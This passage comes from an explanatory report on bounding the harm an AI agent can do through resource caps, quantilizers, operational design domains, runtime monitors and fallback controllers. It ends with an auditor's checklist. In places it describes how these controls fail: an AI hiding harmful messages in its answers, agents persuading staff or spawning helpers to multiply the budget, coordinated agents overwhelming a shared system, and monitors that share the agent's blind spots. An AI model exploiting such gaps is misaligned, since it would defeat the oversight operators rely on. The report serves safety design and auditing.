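Ammann thinks the approach suits fields that scientists understand well and that chaos doesn't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where the outcome depends on individual people, unless there are enough of them for their differences to average out, and Ammann doesn't consider it promising for chatbots.

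An agent can undo that averaging. Suppose each of 10,000 households has a 10% chance of charging a car at six o'clock, independently of the others. About 1,000 will do so, and the number will practically never exceed 1,200. But if the agent that manages the grid offers everyone free electricity at six, all 10,000 may plug in at once. The limit of 1,200 depended on the households deciding independently, which they may no longer do once they all receive the same offer.

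### When people may react in any way

A model can list possible behaviours for each person, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, instead of averaging over people. Longer lists are safer but raise the bound.

Suppose an agent may send one message a day to each of 20 employees at a company with 200 staff and 10 million dollars in its account. Impact is the money that leaves the account that day because of the agent. If the staff may react in any way at all, the bound is the whole account. It is certainly true, but it is vacuous, because it excludes nothing that the company fears. The modeller can lower it by adding restrictions one at a time:

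| Restriction added | Largest loss | What supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $10 million | The account holds no more |
| Nobody can pay out more than $5,000 a day | $1 million | The payment software blocks larger sums |
| Only the 20 people who get a message react | $100,000 | A belief that nobody passes a message on |
| At most 5 of the 20 do what it asks | $25,000 | A belief about how persuasive any message can be |
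| Those 5 phone the finance office before paying more than $1,000, and it refuses | $5,000 | A belief about office habits |

If the company can accept a loss of 50,000 dollars, the proof needs the first four rows. A reviewer can verify the limit in the payment software by reading its code and checking who can change it. The next two restrictions are empirical claims about people, and they reduce the bound from 1 million dollars to 25,000. If 11 people do what the message asks, the loss can reach 55,000 dollars, even though the proof contains no mistake.

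The company might test its staff with fake messages and find that only 2 of 20 respond. But the agent may write better messages than the testers, or choose the 20 most trusting employees. If the modeller guards against this by assuming that all 20 respond, the bound returns to 100,000 dollars, which is too high.

Probabilities can help, but they don't remove the need for such claims. Suppose each recipient has at most a 10% chance of complying, whatever the message says, and nobody else reacts. The expected loss is then at most 20 × 10% × 5,000 = 10,000 dollars. The modeller needs only an upper limit on the chance of compliance, but that limit is still a claim about people, and it has to hold for messages that nobody has written yet.

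### Designing systems that people can verify

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of Dalrymple's paper, replies to the critics that people can design systems to be verifiable. Proving that an arbitrary piece of DNA is harmless to humans may be hopeless. It is far easier to build a synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens and prove that it always does, because that proof concerns the machine instead of the human body. Such a synthesiser gives no protection against a pathogen missing from the list.

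Engineers can reduce the amplification itself. They can put the lamp and the floodgate on separate circuits, or fit a motor that can open the gate no more than a few centimetres an hour. The company could require a second approval for payments from someone the agent can't message. This replaces a belief about 20 people with a rule in software, although a colleague the agent has persuaded may still talk the second person into approving.

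Ammann suggests designing the agent's channel to the world to defend against an AI that hides harmful messages in its answers. The operator accepts an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information.

Capping the AI's choice at one bit leaves the verifier with two behaviours to bound instead of countless ones. A cap of 20 bits would leave about a million. One bit can still open a floodgate if the correct answer happens to open it, so the verifier needs a world model even for two behaviours. Many tasks have several good answers, and for these Ammann suggests limiting the information in the AI's choice, but to more than one bit.

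Omohundro's argument is strongest for systems that somebody designs, such as locks, chips and control rooms. It is weaker for the public, which nobody designs, and for open networks, where a design rule helps only as far as participants follow it.

### Replacing the bound with a trusted distribution

Another option is to rely on a record of behaviour that people already trust, instead of claiming that no behaviour within the cap can do much harm. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) describes an agent, called a quantilizer, that starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how often careful employees take each action. It ranks the actions by its own score and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities in the trusted distribution.

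If q is 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was for the employees. In general, if p(a) is the trusted probability of action a, the quantilizer chooses a with a probability of at most p(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm that each action does and adding up gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution

The bound holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, even if nobody can write that measure down. It also doesn't require a Lipschitz constant or any other limit on amplification.

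Suppose a careful operator in the dam's control room flips the dangerous switch once in every 10 million actions, and each flip does 5 million dollars of damage. The average harm is then 50 cents per action. With q at 1%, the quantilizer flips the switch at most once in 100,000 actions, so its expected harm is at most 50 dollars per action. An agent that always took the highest-scoring action would flip the switch every time if flooding the valley scored highest.

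An assumption about the environment remains, because the operator still has to know that trusted behaviour does little harm on average. To be 95% confident that people flip the switch less than once in 10 million actions, the operator would need about 30 million recorded actions without a flip. At one action a minute, collecting them would take 57 years. An action must also have the same effects whether the agent or an employee takes it, which may not be true if people treat a machine's messages differently.

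Long plans weaken the bound. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps, and careful employees take each one independently 10% of the time. On average, they complete the whole sequence once in 10 billion attempts. An agent that applies q = 10% separately at each step could complete it every time, if the harmful step always scored highest. Applying q once to whole plans keeps the factor at 10, but then the operator needs a trusted distribution over whole plans, most of which nobody has tried.

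A smaller q lets the agent pick better actions but loosens the bound, and an agent that stays close to what employees do can't do much better than they do. The guarantee also depends on the agent choosing its actions in the prescribed way, whereas a resource cap is meant to hold whatever the agent does within it. For an environment with a long record of harmless human work, a bound on average harm may still be easier to defend than a bound that covers everything anyone could do there.

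### What the Safeguarded AI programme models

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Ammann directs at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and will run until the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, with a verified "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world.

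The first application projects covered several partly open environments. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, which ran from February 2025 to May 2026, dealt with electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. The University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) describes another team's study of automated driving in simulated environments. A third team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

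The programme then turned to software. According to its overview page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes. By autumn 2026 it was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims ranged from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes this change to the speed of AI progress, and Ammann adds that international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. The change is therefore not evidence that modelling the physical world failed. Cybersecurity is urgent, and formal proofs have already held up in that field. In an earlier American programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

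The programme still aims to cover wider environments. ARIA's *Funded projects* sets the theory teams the goal of soundly over-approximating many kinds of application. Ammann's thesis lists power grids, transport, robots among people, epidemics and the climate as possible subjects. It also describes specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, which is close to what is needed to support a claim about a capped agent.

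Ammann writes that the programme may have to verify scientific models, including those of epidemics, ecosystems and whole economies, for consistency instead of correctness. Consistency would make such models easier to audit and combine, but it can't support a cap, because a consistent model can still leave out the wire to the floodgate.

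## Setting the cap and checking the assumption while the agent runs

Suppose an operator will accept at most 10,000 dollars of damage and has the bound γR + β, with a gain γ of 50 and an offset β of 2,000 dollars. Subtracting the offset from 10,000 leaves 8,000 dollars, and dividing that by 50 gives a cap of 160 dollars.

The arithmetic is easy, but the answer depends heavily on the gain and the offset:

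| Gain | Offset | Highest cap the bound supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | $2,000 | $160 |
| 50 | $6,000 | $80 |
| 500 | $2,000 | $16 |
| 5,000 | $2,000 | $1.60 |
| any | above $10,000 | none |

If the gain is probably 50 but might be 5,000, a worst-case guarantee requires the $1.60 cap. With a $160 cap and a gain of 5,000, the damage could reach $802,000.

An operator who trusts their probability estimates for the gain can make a weaker claim, one that limits only the expected damage. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the gain is 50 and a 10% chance that it is 5,000. The average gain is then 545, and a cap of $14.67 keeps the expected damage within $10,000. But if the gain turns out to be 5,000, that cap allows about $75,000 of damage.

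Khan found that common tools check spending only after each call, so the limit in the software may have to be lower than the calculated cap. If one call can cost up to 10 dollars, the software should refuse new calls once spending passes 150 dollars.

### When the cap is too small for the job

It often helps to start from how much the agent needs for the job. If it needs 40 dollars, the operator has to justify assuming that the gain is at most 8,000/40 = 200. Justifying that bound may be easier than finding the true gain, and the operator can see early whether the project is hopeless.

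If the evidence shows only that the gain is at most 5,000, splitting the work into 25 runs of $1.60 doesn't help, because the effects of the runs can add up. Splitting the work would help if somebody checked each run and undid any damage before the next. The operator could also reduce the gain itself, for example by holding every payment for a day so that a person can cancel it.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a sufficiently conservative safety layer could block every action and still pass certification. They cite a system called VeriGuard, which stopped nearly all attacks on an agent without greatly reducing how often it completed its tasks. That result is encouraging for filters that block particular bad actions, but a $1.60 budget blocks good and bad purchases alike. Staff who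 see an agent run out of money every morning will probably raise its cap, and the guarantee doesn't cover the higher cap.

### Forty agents with 160 dollars each

If forty copies of the agent run in the same environment, each with its own cap of 160 dollars, together they can spend 6,400 dollars. If their effects add, they can do 50 × 6,400 + 2,000 = 322,000 dollars of damage while every copy stays within its cap. To keep the total within 10,000 dollars, the copies have to share a single cap of 160 dollars, which is 4 dollars each if split evenly.

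This calculation counts the offset once, which is right if the offset comes from a single store, such as the water behind a dam. If each copy instead has its own free channel that can do 2,000 dollars of damage, four copies have a combined offset of 8,000 dollars, which leaves them 40 dollars to share. Five copies can spend nothing, and no cap works for six or more.

An operator who starts one agent can end up with 40 without planning to. If the agent starts three helpers, each of those starts three more, and each of those starts another three, the total is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an Anthropic product that limits both the depth of delegation and the number of agents running at once.

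Sharing the budget may still not be enough, because agents that act at the same moment can do more damage than the sum of what each could do alone. Suppose a payment system crashes if it receives more than 1,000 requests in a minute, and a crash costs its users 50,000 dollars. Each agent can send at most 30 requests a minute, at 1 cent each. One agent can't crash the system however long it runs, but forty agents can send 1,200 requests in the same minute and crash it for 12 dollars, well within the shared budget of 160 dollars. The gain of 50 may have been correct for one agent, but the group needs a bound on the gain of all forty acting together, and a shared limit on requests per minute.

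Agents can act together without conspiring. The Singapore report summarises work by Google DeepMind on agents that overwhelm a shared resource, and on agents that learn to coordinate without communicating. If forty copies of one model read the same announcement at nine o'clock, they may well all respond at one minute past. Bensalem and colleagues restrict their safety architecture to single agents, partly because agents can mislead one another through messages that each look harmless. They say extending it to groups will be their highest priority once they have solved the remaining problems for single agents.

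### Writing down the conditions

A gain of 50 holds only under certain conditions, and a safety claim should list them. Safety engineers call such a list an operational design domain. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where the list can restrict the weather, the place, the time of day and the kind of traffic, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026). A car approved for motorways in clear weather is then not approved for city streets in snow.

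*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed such lists for AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to evaluate its risks without one. Aviation regulators face a similar problem and approve particular aircraft designs against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general.

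Bensalem and colleagues apply the idea to agents built on language models. The limits they list cover the physical surroundings, the sensors, circumstances such as the time of day, who may authorise what, and social rules such as privacy. If the agent acts outside these limits, every later guarantee fails. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. The system blocks one visit because of a medical procedure, sets a speed limit in a dim corridor, and asks for help when it finds that someone has moved the furniture in the third room. Within the limits, the system also sets how much autonomy the agent has, which tools it may use, and how long it may run before the next check. It could set the resource cap the same way, lowering it when conditions get worse.

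For the 160-dollar cap, the conditions might be that the lake is at most half full, only one copy of the agent is running, the agent can contact only 50 named servers, and nobody has changed the wiring since the last inspection. Somebody must be able to check each condition. "Normal operation" is too vague to check, because people can disagree about whether the day before a storm is normal.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) write in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that the ranges of some conditions are obvious, but the connections between conditions can be almost impossible to define in advance, especially when they involve the weather. A half-full lake may be safe, and heavy rain may be safe when the lake is nearly empty, but heavy rain on a half-full lake may fill it by evening.

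Christensen and colleagues therefore build the domain from recorded data. Each recorded set of conditions adds support to similar conditions, and a new set counts as inside the domain if its total support passes a threshold. This method can warn the operator of a capped agent that conditions have become unfamiliar. It can't show that the gain is 50 wherever conditions are familiar, and it doesn't account for anything that nobody recorded, such as a new wire.

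Even a well-written claim holds only if the meter is complete, the environment stays within its limits, and the bound is right under those limits. If each of these has at least a 99% chance of being true, the chances of failure add up to at most 3%, so there is at least a 97% chance that all three are true, even if the failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues add up the chances of failure in the same way for their three layers.

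### Short deployments

The operator can also limit how long the claim has to hold. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an agent for a fixed period. If nobody has verified the agent again by then, it shuts down or switches to a safe mode.

Their formula for a model that may be wrong at each step, (1 − ε)^n, shows what a short period gains:

| Chance of an error per step, ε | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
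| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

The multiplication assumes that ε limits the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, errors at different steps could fall in different runs, and the guaranteed chance that the model is right at every step is 1 − nε. For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% when ε is one in a million, but zero when ε is one in 1,000.

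Showing that ε is at most one in a million also takes a lot of evidence. If steps are independent and conditions don't change, the operator needs about 3 million steps without an error to be 95% confident that ε is that low.

Dividing 1,000 steps into ten periods helps only if people check the model between periods. The division doesn't make the model more reliable, because with ε at one in 1,000, each period of 100 steps has a 90% chance of being free of errors, but the chance for all ten together is still 37%. If a check finds the error, the agent acts on a wrong model for at most 100 steps instead of 1,000. Rerunning the same proof on the same model won't find the error, so the check has to do more than that.

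Renewal can also hide accumulating damage. If each monthly approval comes with a new 160-dollar budget and a new baseline, the agent may do up to 10,000 dollars of damage every month, or 120,000 dollars in a year, even though every monthly claim was true. The operator should therefore keep running totals of spending and impact, and measure impact against what would have happened if the agent had never started.

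*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a trade-off in choosing the length of each period: a shorter period is easier to verify, but leaves less time to verify the next one. If each check takes six hours and each approval lasts one hour, the agent will spend most of the day waiting.

### Monitoring and fallback

Between checks, a monitor can compare what happens with what the model allows. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes ModelPlex, a method that derives such monitors from a verified model. The monitor starts from one set of sensor readings and tests whether the model allows the next set to follow.

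In the help desk example, the backlog starts at 100 emails and the agent adds at most 3 a day. Under the model, the backlog should be at most 39 after one day. If the monitor reads 60, the model is wrong, perhaps because each of the agent's emails prompts several replies.

When the monitor raises an alarm, something else has to take over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a powerful but not fully verified controller does the normal work and a backup controller takes over if the monitor detects danger. In one aircraft collision-avoidance system, the backup rolls the aircraft and pulls it up in a fixed manoeuvre.

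The backup doesn't have to be verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use checks during operation instead. They show that neural networks can prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes give unsafe commands. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version in which the backup takes over at the next step if two more steps under the main controller would put the system beyond the backup's ability to recover.

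For an agent that buys things, the backup could be a short program that stops new orders and cancels those that haven't shipped. Before each purchase, the system would check that cancelling was still possible. But this check relies on the world model, so it can wrongly approve an action whose effects the model leaves out.

Switching the agent off may not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that it would be dangerous to disable the controller of a moving car. The Singapore report makes whoever controls the agent's computing environment responsible for stopping the agent and, when necessary, reversing the agent's effects. It also recommends that monitoring run independently of the agent, so that it doesn't rely on the agent's own reports.

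A monitor that runs the same language model as the agent is less independent than it seems. Bensalem and colleagues warn that one model used at several layers can fail at all of them at once. If the agent makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of runs, an independent monitor that misses 1% of those mistakes would let one through in every 10,000 runs, while a monitor that misses all of them because it shares the agent's blind spot would let one through in every 100.

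### How much a deviation grows before the fallback works

Suppose the damage grows by half at each step. After five steps it is 1.5^5, or about 7.6, times as large. If the fallback takes effect five steps after the damage passes the alarm level, the alarm has to go off at 10,000/1.5^5, or about 1,317 dollars.

| Delay | Growth | Highest alarm level that keeps damage within $10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
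| 1 step | 1.5 times | $6,667 |
| 5 steps | 7.6 times | $1,317 |
| 10 steps | 58 times | $173 |
| 20 steps | 3,325 times | $3 |

The delay includes the time between readings. If the monitor takes a reading every three steps and the fallback takes two more steps to work, damage just below the alarm level at one reading can grow for five steps before the fallback stops it.

Ordinary variation in the measured damage limits how low the alarm level can be. If the damage often varies by 500 dollars for unrelated reasons, an alarm at 1,317 dollars is workable, but one at 173 dollars would go off so often that people would learn to ignore it.

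The calculation also relies on an upper limit on growth. If the damage doubles at each step instead, it grows 32-fold in five steps, so an alarm set at 1,317 dollars lets it reach about 42,000 dollars. The operator needs a bound on amplification to set the alarm, so a monitor can't replace that bound.

### What a monitor can and cannot catch

Monitors work best on gradual changes in quantities that someone measures, such as a growing backlog or a rising lake level. They are most useful when they detect, before any harm occurs, that a condition is about to fail.

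The operator also has to know how a change in the environment affects the claim. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes this point about self-driving cars, which have to detect worsening visibility and also work out its consequences for safety. Suppose a sensor shows that the lake has risen and the offset has grown from 2,000 to 6,000 dollars. The operator should then lower the cap from 160 to 80 dollars. But if the agent has already spent 100 dollars, the bound allows 11,000 dollars of damage, and it is too late to lower the cap. The operator should have based the original cap on the largest offset that could arise before there was time to react.

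A sudden change leaves no such time. If flipping the switch opens the floodgate within a second and the monitor reads the water level only once a minute, the flood starts before the first alarm.

Some actions can't be undone even if the monitor detects them immediately. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) distinguishes a bad command, which the system can discard before carrying it out, from an error in the model, which shows up only through its physical effects. For example, a monitor can block an email that breaks a written rule, but if the rules allow an email that starts a panic, there is no evidence of the error until the panic begins, and by then people have already read the email.

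Monitors also miss harm that nobody measures, such as the time outsiders lose to the agent's messages, and they can miss damage that is too small to notice in any one place. If an alarm goes off only when a customer loses more than 50 dollars, the agent can take 40 dollars from each of 10,000 customers without triggering it.

### Questions for an auditor

Engineers in safety-critical industries often present their evidence as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a form that suits a capped agent. The argument is that the system is safe while it stays within a tested range, and that it moves to a safe state when it leaves that range.

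An auditor can ask the following questions of anyone who claims that a cap limits an agent's impact. If any answer resembles the one on the right, the auditor should reject the claim until someone fixes the problem.

| Question | Answer that should sink the claim |
| --- | --- |
| What can the agent do without using the capped resource? | "It can send email, but email is free." |
| Can it use anyone else's money, computers or labour? | "Yes, but we count only its own account." |
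| What score would a known disaster get on your measure of impact? | "A low one." |
| Where does the gain come from? | "It's the largest we have seen in tests." |
| What could the environment release after a tiny input? | "We assumed nothing." |
| Does the bound cover the worst behaviour the cap permits? | "It covers 99.9% of random behaviours." |
| How long do you count the effects? | "Until the agent stops." |
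| Can the agent spend what it earns? | "Yes, the cap applies to its starting balance." |
| How many agents can act at once, and do they share the cap? | "Each has its own." |
| Under which conditions does the bound hold, and who checks them? | "Normal conditions. Nobody has reported a problem." |
| How much can the damage grow between the first sign and the fallback? | "We would notice quickly." |
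| What can the fallback not undo? | "We haven't made a list." |
| Can the agent do its job within the cap? | "Not always, so staff raise the cap when it runs out." |
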